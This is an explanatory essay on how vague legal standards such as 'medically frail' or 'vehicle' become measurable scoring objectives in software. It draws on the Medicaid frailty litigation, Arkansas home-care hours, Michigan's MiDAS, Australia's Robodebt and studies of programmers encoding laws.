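# Turning undefined legal standards into scoring objectives

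## Legal standards, scores and the choices between them

A US law requires some adults to work, study or volunteer 80 hours a month to keep their public health insurance, but it exempts anyone who is "medically frail." A program can add up the hours, but before it can apply the exemption, someone has to decide which entries in a medical record amount to frailty.

Many laws and policies rest on undefined terms such as "reasonable," "fair" and "danger to the community." Agencies now hand some of the decisions under these laws and policies to software, and whoever builds the software has to replace the term with something measurable. The builder may be an agency engineer, a contractor, a data scientist or, increasingly, an AI system. The measurable replacement is called a scoring objective, and it is the quantity that the system computes, predicts or maximizes. How well it fits the legal term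 depends on choices that the term does not settle.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between legal tests written as rules and those written as standards. A rule fixes its conditions in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard uses general terms and leaves their application to judgment, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing, with lawmakers giving a rule its content before people act and a judge or official giving a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards usually take more work to use, both for people working out what is allowed and for officials judging what they did. Since a law is drafted once but applied in every case, rules tend to be worth the extra drafting where there are many similar cases. People are also more likely to comply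 with content they can look up easily.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), a later encyclopedia entry by Kaplow, distinguishes a law's level of detail, or how finely it separates kinds of behavior, from its timing, or when someone supplies those distinctions. A rule can have any level of detail, from a crude distinction to forty pages of them.

Automating a standard changes when its content is decided. A conventional program needs its instructions before the first applicant applies, so the builder does the work that Kaplow assigns to the writer of a rule. The builder may not have been asked to make law and may not notice doing so.

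Rules are much easier to apply, but legislatures often write standards because their members disagree. Legislators who would fight for months over a list of qualifying illnesses can all vote for "frail." Sometimes a legislature is vague on purpose because it expects an agency with more expertise to fill in the detail. Some vagueness is also unavoidable, since no one can list every case in advance. The usual example is a rule banning vehicles from a park.

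### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes is debatable. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Examining a roller skate more closely does not settle whether it counts as a vehicle. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," Hart wrote, so somebody has to take responsibility for the classification and its consequences.

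The example almost certainly came from a criminal case. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) traced it to *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an airplane was a vehicle under a federal statute against moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

Hart returned to the example of vehicles in the park in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* uses the term "open texture" for the uncertainty of general words in borderline cases, and explains it by two handicaps. Lawmakers do not know every combination of facts that will arise, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had preferred quiet to the use of cars and buses there, but had never considered whether quiet mattered more than children's pleasure in electric toy cars.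 Studying the word "vehicle" cannot reveal a choice that nobody made. A drafter settles such questions "in advance, but also in the dark" by picking a few features of the ordinary car and using them to decide every case.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, countered with the example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that some patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that the rule covers it and argued that nobody can tell without asking what the rule is for. Schauer reads the example as a challenge to the idea that language alone fixes even the core. The truck is also an awkward case for automation, because an image classifier would label it a vehicle with high confidence, and that would not settle whether the rule covers it.

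Hart's chapter describes several ways legal systems handle open texture. When cases vary in important and unpredictable ways, a legislature can require a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work and leave an administrative body to specify what counts in each industry, perhaps after hearing arguments on both sides. When cases vary but ordinary experience covers them, as with careless injury, lawmakers can require reasonable care and let courts correct people afterwards. A plain rule works best when one fact outweighs nearly everything else, as with killing, where a ban needs only a few exceptions, such as self-defense.

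### From the park gate to a score

Suppose the city replaces the warden at the park gate with a camera. A contractor will give each arriving object a score for "vehicle," and a barrier will drop when the score is high enough.

The vocabulary for what the contractor does comes from measurement theory in the social sciences, which Jacobs and Wallach applied to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). A construct is a trait that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. The paper's examples include socioeconomic status and a teacher's effectiveness. At the gate, the construct is being a vehicle in the sense that matters for this rule, which roughly means being something that would spoil the peace of the park. Judging this takes assumptions, even if a vehicle seems easy to see. Jacobs and Wallach show that even measuring a person's height takes assumptions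 about shoes and hair, and standing height may be the wrong thing to measure for a wheelchair user.

To operationalize a construct is to specify the measurements or conditions that will count as it, such as having four wheels and a motor. A proxy is a recorded quantity that someone uses in place of the construct, such as the length of the object in the picture. If the contractor would rather train a model on past cases than write conditions, the system also needs a target variable, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. The city has no record of what would have spoiled the peace of the park, but it does have ten years of the warden's tickets, so the target variable becomes "the warden wrote a ticket." The label for each past case is "ticket" or "no ticket." The trained model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the number above which the barrier drops.

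The system now predicts what one warden would have done, including that warden's leniency toward ice-cream vans. Testing may not reveal this, because when the test cases carry the same mistaken labels as the training cases, nobody can tell when the model is wrong (Passi and Barocas, 2019, *Problem Formulation and Fairness*). A model that allows every ice-cream van will get a perfect score.

Measurement theory offers better checks than a test on held-back tickets. One is reliability, which means that the same object should get about the same score each time it is measured. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model based on students' test scores rated him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something else. A reliable score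 can still be wrong, however, so another check is construct validity, which is whether the score captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, which would look something like this at the gate.

| Aspect of validity | General question | For the park camera |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do cars score high and strollers low? |
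| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing beyond it? | Does length leave out noise and speed? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | Do scores match the views of several experienced wardens? |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Do wheelchairs score like scooters? |
| Predictive | Does it go with related facts that played no part in building it? | Do high scores go with complaints and injuries? |
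| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Do average scores fall when the road to the gate is closed? |
| Consequential | What happens once people act on it? | Do disabled visitors stop coming? |

A measure passes or fails these tests by degrees, and the evidence can mislead. Agreement between two measures means little if they share a flaw. For example, a second camera trained on the same warden's tickets would agree closely with the first, including where the warden was wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the framework to a newer kind of model than it was written for, language models that grade other models' output.

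### What a builder has to choose

A contractor cannot implement a rule about vehicles without interpreting the word "vehicle". The barrier will either let a mobility scooter through or stop it, even if nobody considered that case. Every builder answers the following questions, on purpose or by default.

1. What written conditions will the system apply? Wheels, a motor, a minimum weight, an exception for ambulances. If a language model makes the judgment, the wording of its prompt belongs here.

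2. What outcome will the system predict, if it predicts anything? Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest asking first what one would put to an oracle that knew the future. At the gate that might be "Will this thing hurt or disturb anyone inside?" The builder then compares that with the outcomes on file, and asks for which people or objects the two are likely to come apart.

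3. Which past cases will it learn from, and whose labels? Records are often lopsided. A lender finds out who defaults only among the applicants it approved, to take a case from Coston and colleagues, and a model that looks accurate on those borrowers may do worse on everyone who applies. The warden, likewise, left no notes on anything that slipped in by the back gate.

4. Where does the threshold go? That depends on what each error costs, and stopping an ambulance is much worse than admitting a moped. The model's accuracy figures do not contain this information. Someone has to supply it.

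5. What happens to doubtful cases? The barrier can drop, stay up, or wait while a person looks. Most of Hart's penumbra ends up in this last question, and a system with no procedure for it has in effect decided that every doubtful case is a clear one.

Two competent builders can answer all five differently, each with good reasons. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, call it predictive inconsistency when defensible technical choices give the same person different risk scores. In *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case, one instrument rated the defendant at high risk of another sexual offense and a second rated him at average risk. Part of that difference may come from the labels, since one tool sorts people into three categories and the other into five. A judge reading "high" or "average" in a pre-sentencing report would have no easy way to tell whether it does.

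Builders also do not always treat these as choices about values. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated what a project should predict during the work, influenced by the available data and rarely considering ethics explicitly. The study covered only one company, working on car loans, but their hiring example shows how easily a measurable proxy can replace the original goal. An employer wants "good" salespeople, cannot say how to measure a personable manner, and settles for predicted sales because sales figures are easy to monitor.

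### Three situations that people confuse

When a system like this goes wrong, more data may help if the law is clear and the proxy is bad. It helps much less if the problem is the legal term itself. In either case, critics tend to call the system inaccurate and engineers tend to look for more data.

Universal Credit, the British welfare benefit, used a bad proxy for a clear concept, monthly income. It added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window starting from the date of the claim. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lost benefit as a result. Jacobs and Wallach, who take the case from Human Rights Watch, note that the developers could have caught the problem by moving the start of the window and checking whether the income stayed the same. Crime is a less clear-cut example. Criminal codes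 define offenses at length, but COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, counts a new arrest as reoffending, even though police sometimes arrest innocent people and often arrest nobody for a crime. In both cases, one can say what the right answer would be and show that the measure gets it wrong.

Sometimes the law is vague but someone has the authority to clarify it. If the city never considered electric scooters, the contractor cannot learn from more pictures of scooters whether to stop them, but the city council can decide. Similarly, an agency may have the power to define a "fair rate" or say who is medically frail. The builder's job is to find the open question and send it to the body that can answer it, in a form that body can understand. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction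 between payroll tax software and self-driving cars. In payroll tax software, the ambiguity comes from changing legal language and overlapping jurisdictions, and people who know the field can help resolve it. With self-driving cars, engineers cannot always predict what the system will do, a separate problem that clarifying the law would not solve.

The hardest case is a trait with no agreed meaning. The Extreme Vetting Initiative, a 2017 plan of the US immigration authorities, called for software to predict whether a person would become a "positively contributing member of society." Jacobs and Wallach use the term "essentially contested" for constructs that people understand in several conflicting ways. Their example is fairness, where they argue that disputes over competing formulas are really disputes about values. They advise stating which understanding a measure adopts. This is sensible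 advice for a researcher, but it doesn't settle whether a builder working under a statute has the authority to choose one.

This problem differs from vagueness, even though an authority can define any word it likes. The line between the two does blur, and "danger to the community" probably sits on it. But everyone would call some extreme rates unfair, and people have some shared idea of what regulating rates is for, so they can argue that a proposed definition of a fair rate is wrong. If officials simply announce that a contributing member of society is one who earns above a certain wage, a model may predict very well who earns that much, but it would be accurate only about wages. The tests in the table could not check the score, because each of them needs some understanding of the trait that existed before the announcement, and here there is none.

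## Writing an eligibility standard as codes and formulas

The "medically frail" exemption excuses people from the work requirement in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, which the states run and the federal government helps pay for. Congress added the requirement in July 2025 as part of H.R. 1, a large tax and spending law. From January 1, 2027, it will apply to adults aged 19 to 64 who have Medicaid through its expansion to more low-income people. They can meet it by showing 80 hours a month of work or other qualifying activities, or by attending school at least half-time. *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) reports that the expansion group had roughly 20 million members in 2025. In that rule, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, told states how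 to carry out the law.

Where they can, states have to check exemptions against information they already hold before asking anyone for documents. For medical frailty, that information is mostly insurance claims, so a state needs a definition of frailty that a program can apply to claims.

### The five categories

The law exempts people who are medically frail or have other "special medical needs (as defined by the Secretary)." The Secretary of Health and Human Services writes the definition, but it must include five kinds of people listed in the law.

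| Category in the law | What records can show | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind or disabled, as Social Security law defines those words | Eyesight of 20/200 or worse with correction; an existing disability decision | Whether a person with no such decision could do substantial paid work |
| Substance use disorder | A diagnosis; treatment | Whether a person years into recovery still has the disorder |
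| Disabling mental disorder | A diagnosis; prescriptions; hospital stays | Whether the disorder is disabling |
| Physical, intellectual or developmental disability that significantly impairs an activity of daily living, such as bathing or eating | A diagnosis; sometimes a bill for a wheelchair or a home aide | How much impairment is significant |
| Serious or complex medical condition | A diagnosis; treatment | Whether the condition is serious or complex |

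Some categories use a rule in Kaplow's sense, such as eyesight of 20/200, while others use a standard, such as "serious or complex." Some also include a test of how badly the condition affects the person. A mental disorder has to be disabling, and a physical disability has to impair daily activities, but Congress attached no such test to substance use disorders or serious illnesses. The later dispute was about whether CMS could add one.

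### Nebraska's code list

Nebraska began enforcing the work requirement in May 2026 rather than waiting for 2027, using a list of diagnosis and procedure codes to identify the medically frail. Doctors and hospitals put these codes on the bills, or claims, they send to insurers to show what was wrong with the patient and what they did about it. The program searches the claims for listed codes, and one match is enough for the exemption. CHLPI (2026), a health law center at Harvard, explained that someone with a listed code would not need to take any further action.

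The list includes HIV and viral hepatitis. As CHLPI pointed out, these conditions often do not stop people from working, but people with them need uninterrupted care to stay healthy. Whether the list is too broad depends on what the exemption is for. It should cover a man who feels well and whose HIV is under control if Congress wanted to protect treatment that people cannot safely interrupt, but not if Congress wanted to excuse only people who are too ill to work. More claims data would not show which purpose Congress had, which is the same kind of question Fuller asked about the truck on the pedestal.

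Either way, a code list has practical advantages. Two caseworkers will get the same answer from it, and a doctor who finds a disease missing can ask the state to add it.

### The test that CMS added

CMS issued its rule on June 1, 2026, the deadline Congress had set. Congress had also excused the agency from notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and answers public comments before the rule takes effect. CMS did invite comments, but the comment period closed on July 31, the day the rule took effect.

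*The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), by the health policy organization KFF, reports that states had tentatively made key decisions about the exemption by June. The Illinois Attorney General complained that CMS had told states for months to rely on the definition in the law, and that the states had spent heavily on systems and training as a result.

The rule narrowed that definition. A person still had to belong to one of the five categories, but the condition also had to "significantly impair" the person's ability to comply with the work requirement. CMS argued that the word "frail" implies reduced capacity, so a diagnosis alone cannot make someone frail, and a person who can manage 80 hours a month despite an illness is not frail. The agency cited a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, which found that a condition may be serious and complex for some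 patients at some times and not for others. It also relied on the words "as defined by the Secretary," which appear in no other exemption on the list.

The argument is partly right, since a code list does exempt people whose illness hardly affects them. But many of those people already work 80 hours a month, so exempting them changes little. The added test matters for people who have a listed illness and work fewer hours than that. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's summary, *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*, CMS expected the whole rule to reduce Medicaid enrollment by 2.3 million people in fiscal year 2027.

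CMS defined some terms precisely. It decided that a substance use disorder stops counting after five years of recovery, because by then the risk of relapse is about the same as the general population's risk of developing a disorder. For "serious or complex" conditions, it adapted a list of features from the Institute of Medicine, such as being life-threatening, needing frequent monitoring, or requiring management "to tight physiological parameters." A condition needs only one of them. Type 1 diabetes has at least two, since patients check their blood sugar often and try to keep it within narrow limits. But CMS also named diabetes as a condition it would not typically expect to impair someone's ability to comply, so a person with diabetes would fit the category but usually fail the added test.

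CMS set no measure for the added test. States had to keep lists of conditions that were "auditable, justifiable, and consistent" with the five categories, and CMS expected these lists to consist mostly of billing codes. But a listed code now showed only that someone might qualify, and the state still had to verify the impairment. CMS recommended gathering information about a person's conditions, use of services and level of impairment, such as needing help with bathing. It also allowed states to use claims to compute an acuity score, a number for how sick someone is, and to exempt people above a threshold. Each state chose the score and threshold. CMS wrote that it would be "incredibly difficult to set one standard" for disabling mental disorders.

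The same rule also allows exemptions for people who care for a disabled person, and there CMS did set a number. Caregivers who are neither relatives nor members of the household must provide at least 80 hours of care a month. CMS reasoned that without a minimum, states would have to make subjective judgments and would make them inconsistently. That is just as true of frailty, but impairment has no obvious unit comparable to hours of care, which are easy to count once someone reports them.

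CMS also warned that a state would violate the rule if audits found that it frequently approved people with little evidence of impairment. It expected the number of people states classified as frail to fall over time and then level off. An engineer had good reason to set a strict threshold, because there was no official measure of impairment to cite when defending a generous one to auditors.

### Why claims data cannot show impairment

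An insurance claim is a request for payment, so it records the facts an insurer needs to decide what it owes: who treated the patient, when, for what diagnosis and with what procedure. It doesn't record whether the patient can stand behind a counter for four hours, because that rarely affects the bill.

Two women with multiple sclerosis might both see a neurologist twice a year and take the same drug, though one works in an office and the other is so exhausted by noon that she cannot keep a job. Their claims could be identical, and then any formula that uses only claims would give them the same score, which would be wrong for one of them.

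Acuity scores do not solve this because they add up diagnoses and services, which depend on how much care a person received. Someone too depressed to make appointments may have almost no claims and score lower than someone who feels fine but has dozens of claims because their kidney disease is closely monitored.

Some claims are better evidence of impairment, and a builder should use them. A bill for a wheelchair or a home aide is evidence that a person has trouble with everyday tasks. But CMS's test concerned 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, and a person who needs help getting dressed may do well at a desk job. Social Security examiners apply a published grid to a similar question about work, but they first collect evidence of what the applicant can still do.

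Training a model on past cases also could not have solved the state's problem. A model that predicts inability to comply needs past cases labeled "unable to comply," and employment records show only who did not work. A person may be out of work because of illness, because a factory closed, or by choice. The people who clearly can work 80 hours already meet the requirement, so the state has to decide exemptions for people whose employment records don't show whether they could.

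CMS recognized part of this problem, namely that claims arrive late and that a new applicant may have none because they had no insurance. The rule forbids states from treating missing claims as proof that someone is not frail, and requires them to let the person send documents, such as a statement from a doctor or therapist. People whose exemptions the software cannot confirm therefore have to submit paperwork.

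The rule also bars states from considering medical information more than 12 months old. From 2028, a person with no other evidence can get the exemption by making a statement under penalty of perjury, but only once during a continuous period of enrollment. In CMS's example, someone who qualifies this way in February 2028 needs claims or documents at the August renewal. Even if the same person later develops a different illness, a second sworn statement will not be enough.

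### The ruling of October 29

Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia, but not Nebraska, sued in June 2026. In July Judge Richard Stearns, of the federal court in Boston, refused to suspend the rule while the case went on. Stearns (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, was not persuaded that the states faced irreparable harm, partly because the federal government had promised to pay 90% of the cost of changing their eligibility systems. He did not decide whether the added test was lawful. He called the extent of the Secretary's power to interpret the law a difficult issue that needed a fuller record, including the data and medical judgments behind the rule.

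On October 29 Stearns struck down the added test. According to ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026), people in the five categories no longer have to show that their condition also impairs their ability to meet the work requirement. Law360's *Judge Rejects Extra Hurdle For Medicaid Frailty Exemption* reports that he ruled this way because Congress had not delegated to the executive the task of deciding who is too frail to meet the requirement. This time he also accepted that the states faced irreparable harm, because they would have to make "costly and intensive alterations" to their verification systems.

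Stearns upheld the 12-month limit on medical evidence and the limit of one sworn statement per enrollment, finding that the government had offered a "non-frivolous rationale" for each. Neither provision defines frailty, but both affect who gets the exemption. A woman with a stable illness who last saw a specialist 14 months ago is still ill, but her old claims no longer count. A builder who implements the definition correctly but ignores the rules of evidence could misjudge how many frail people the system will find.

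The exemption is now much easier to program because claims record diagnoses. KFF's *Court Decision Eases Burden of Proof to Qualify for Medical Frailty Exclusion* (2026) predicted simpler verification and fewer people losing coverage over paperwork, if the ruling holds. Morgan Henderson, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, expected the ruling to help people who are "sick but they're not quite sick enough," as quoted in Hays Post's *Judge blocks Trump admin. Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026). The work requirement still stands, and states still have to decide which codes count as a "disabling" disorder or a "serious or complex" condition. CMS declined to comment on the ruling. It could still appeal, as Parduhn noted the next day in *Judge strikes down CMS 'medical frailty' policy for Medicaid work requirements* (2026).

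### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Unlike a code list, the formula that Arkansas introduced in 2016 was not easy to inspect. It set how many hours of home care Medicaid would cover for older and disabled people who might otherwise have to live in a nursing home. Before then, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgment to recommend hours. Under the new system, the nurse asked more than 200 questions, and software used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups, each with its own allowance of hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not change the result.

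State officials defended the formula as fairer because different nurses had given similar people different hours. The grouping method was also supported by research showing which kinds of patients tend to use more care, but that research did not establish how much care people should get. Arkansas chose the hours for each group, which would have been a policy decision even if the software had worked perfectly.

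During the litigation, it emerged that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The contractor had also installed a version that left out problems related to diabetes. Other errors came from the questions. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was literally true but made the person appear to need less help.

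Bradley Ledgerwood and several other recipients sued in state court. The trial judge temporarily blocked the formula, and in November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The trial judge made the ban permanent in May 2018. The recipients won because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting the formula. The courts did not decide whether the formula measured need correctly, so the state could in principle have adopted it again with proper notice. The state moved to a different assessment in 2019.

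### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Among other things, it looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Under state law, fraud required intent, and a mismatch can show that somebody made an error without showing that the claimant lied.

Some of the mismatches arose even when claimants had made no error. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the system spread the quarterly wages evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, was laid off, and truthfully reported no earnings after that. The system would assign them $600 in wages for every week of the quarter, making their truthful reports look false.

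MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. The system issued a finding of fraud if the person did not reply within ten days or chose certain multiple-choice answers. It thus treated many people who had missed a message as having "intentionally misled the agency." The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment and interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

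The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85% of those were wrong. An earlier review of about 22,000 cases had found an error rate of 93%. Employees had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. The error rate was about half as high when employees were involved, but thousands of people in that group were still falsely accused. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

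### Averaged income in Australia

Australia spread income over a much longer period in a debt-recovery program commonly called Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The law clearly based unemployment and student benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. Robodebt typically divided the annual income by 26 and compared the result with the person's fortnightly reports. If the average was higher, the government demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

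Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

- With actual income: The person earned nothing while on benefits, so the correct payment was A$500 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500. The person received exactly that.
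- With averaged income: A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 a fortnight. The benefit falls by half of A$900, which is A$450, leaving A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 in total.
- The alleged debt: A$6,500 minus A$650 is A$5,850. The real debt is zero.

Averaging works for someone with the same income all year but does badly for people who move in and out of work, and they are the people most likely to claim unemployment benefits. Getting the fortnightly figures from employers was a better option for the agency, but it took staff time. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the program began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

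In November 2019 the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund the money, and a settlement that a court approved in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission called the program "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, bringing total compensation to A$587 million before legal and administrative costs.

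### Where the four cases differ

In all four cases, officials tried to decide a legal question with information that did not contain the answer, and left it largely to individuals to correct mistakes. Testing the software on a few sample patients with cerebral palsy could have exposed the coding error in Arkansas. But MiDAS and Robodebt could have passed every test against their specifications, because the specifications were wrong.

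CMS handled missing information more carefully than Michigan or Australia did. In both programs, a person who did not respond could end up with a debt. CMS's rule does not let a state reject someone merely because claims are missing, although a person who then cannot produce documents may still lose coverage.

The cases also needed different fixes. Australia could have asked for payslips. Michigan needed an investigator to find out why the figures didn't match and whether the person had meant to deceive anyone. Arkansas needed to correct its software and decide openly how many hours each group should get. For medical frailty, the states could have learned more about impairment from doctors' reports, but someone first had to decide whether impairment was part of the exemption. CMS and the states gave opposite answers, and the states had already started building their systems.

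## How differently people and language models read the same text

CMS and the states predictably disagreed about what "frail" meant, since they had money and policy at stake. People with nothing at stake also disagree when they turn the same law into software, even a law as simple as a speed limit.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue mock speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. They worked separately, but all used the same record of a Toyota Prius's speeds during an hour-long commute and the same speed limits for the route.

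The number of tickets for that one drive ranged from zero to one for every recorded speed above the limit, as an Oxford ethics blog reported in Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*

Suppose a car records its speed once a second, and the driver spends ten minutes at 38 miles an hour where the limit is 35. A program that counts every reading as an offense would issue 600 tickets. One that counts an unbroken stretch of speeding as a single offense would issue one ticket, and one that allows a margin of five miles an hour would issue none. The law sets the limit but may not define when one offense ends and the next begins. Lawmakers had little reason to define this when an officer with a radar gun took one reading and wrote one ticket.

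The researchers gave each group of programmers different instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law," and some of its members found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Other programmers worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes part of the variation to whether programmers enforced every violation or followed the intent of the law by tolerating minor ones. Police officers usually allow 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit, but a programmer has to pick an exact number, which the intent of the law doesn't provide.

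There is a good case for some margin. During the test drive, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it, so a program with no margin would have punished something the driver could hardly prevent. Practical Ethics also raises the possibility that legislators pass strict laws expecting, or even hoping, that officers will miss some violations. If so, software that catches every violation makes the law harsher than legislators wanted, even though it follows the text exactly. Designers sometimes depart from a clear rule on purpose. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated ball and strike calls, found such a gap between the rule and what the technology enforces.

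The researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software. All but one said no, and that one would agree only if first given a secret exemption.

Shay and colleagues recommended that a legislature or police agency write a software specification and test the result thoroughly. They also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because details that look minor can change the outcome enough that someone with the power to make rules needs to decide them. Harry Surden, who moderated the conference session, pointed out that the makers of TurboTax, a tax preparation program, already make many judgments about tax law that the tax authorities accept more or less without question.

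A specification helps only with the choices its author notices. Someone who has never seen second-by-second data might write three careful pages on speed limits in school zones without saying what counts as one offense.

### Agreement on terms and on rules

The West Point students had no legal training, which might explain some of the spread. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, ran a smaller experiment with three legally trained research assistants. The assistants had already worked together on turning Australian laws into code, so they could be expected to write more similar programs than most people would.

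The three coders encoded provisions of Australia's Copyright Act in a language designed for legal rules. They first defined terms, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program." They then combined the terms into rules of the form "if these things are true, this use is permitted." In the first week, they had up to seven and a half hours to separately encode exceptions that allow people to use copyrighted work for research, criticism, parody and news. They could not talk to each other.

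In the second week, they encoded different sections of the same law, but first they met for two hours and agreed on a list of key terms. Then they worked alone again, with the list to refer to.

Witt and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of items two coders shared by the average number each wrote. If one coder wrote 60 terms, another wrote 40, and they shared 10, the similarity would be 10 divided by 50, or 20%. The table gives averages over the three pairs of coders. "After cleanup" means after the researchers fixed capitalization, verb tenses, filler words such as "the," and rules that would not run.

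| What the coders shared | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after cleanup | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after cleanup | 17% | 39% |

The meeting seems to have helped a great deal with terms, though part of the improvement came from the coders having the same list in front of them. It helped much less with the rules. Even after cleanup, the average similarity of the rules was well under half, and only one pair of coders exceeded half, and only slightly.

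Some of those mismatches are harmless. The rule "if A or B, then C" means the same as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C," but the comparison counts them as different. For one section that excludes computer programs, one coder put the exclusion inside the main rule, and another wrote a separate exception that overrides the main rule. Witt and colleagues considered both technically sound. The table therefore overstates how much the coders disagreed about the law.

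One coder used a single term for "research or study," while another wrote eight, including separate terms for works made by people lecturing and by people teaching. If a court later distinguished research from study, a program built on the single term would have to be rewritten to do the same. There were only three coders, and the sections changed each week, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of what other teams would achieve.

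Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend a separate legal check, in which people compare the code with the meaning a court would give the statute, considering its context and purpose as well as its words. This check resolved many difficulties, but some depend on facts that nobody has until a case comes up. The coders marked terms that would need human judgment with an asterisk in the description, which takes almost no effort and lets the next engineer see which terms are still vague.

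In a study of the encoding of an Australian law on financial products, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report that people who encoded laws used to treat the work largely as literal translation, but that researchers now question this approach and are trying other ways of interpreting the text.

### Adding a lawyer to the team

People often suggest preventing legal mistakes in software by putting a lawyer on the team. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving 15 teams the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a tool that would ask people about their debts and tell them whether the excerpt applied.

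The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and, in most cases, student loans. Courts all agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so someone who owes both child support and student loans should get an answer about each.

Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly. Eight of the nine teams without a law student got it wrong, and so did five of the six teams with one.

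Most of the computer scientists misread the law. Several teams thought that people who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by enrolling in school. One participant said this "doesn't seem right," but concluded that it was what the text seemed to mean. Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. The computer scientists spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students.

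The law students generally explained the law correctly, but much of what they explained didn't make it into the code. Most of them wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partner, and these often left out what should happen after a user answered "yes." One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, so the tool would never have asked about student loans. The programmers treated these documents as final. When one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team didn't pursue it further. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

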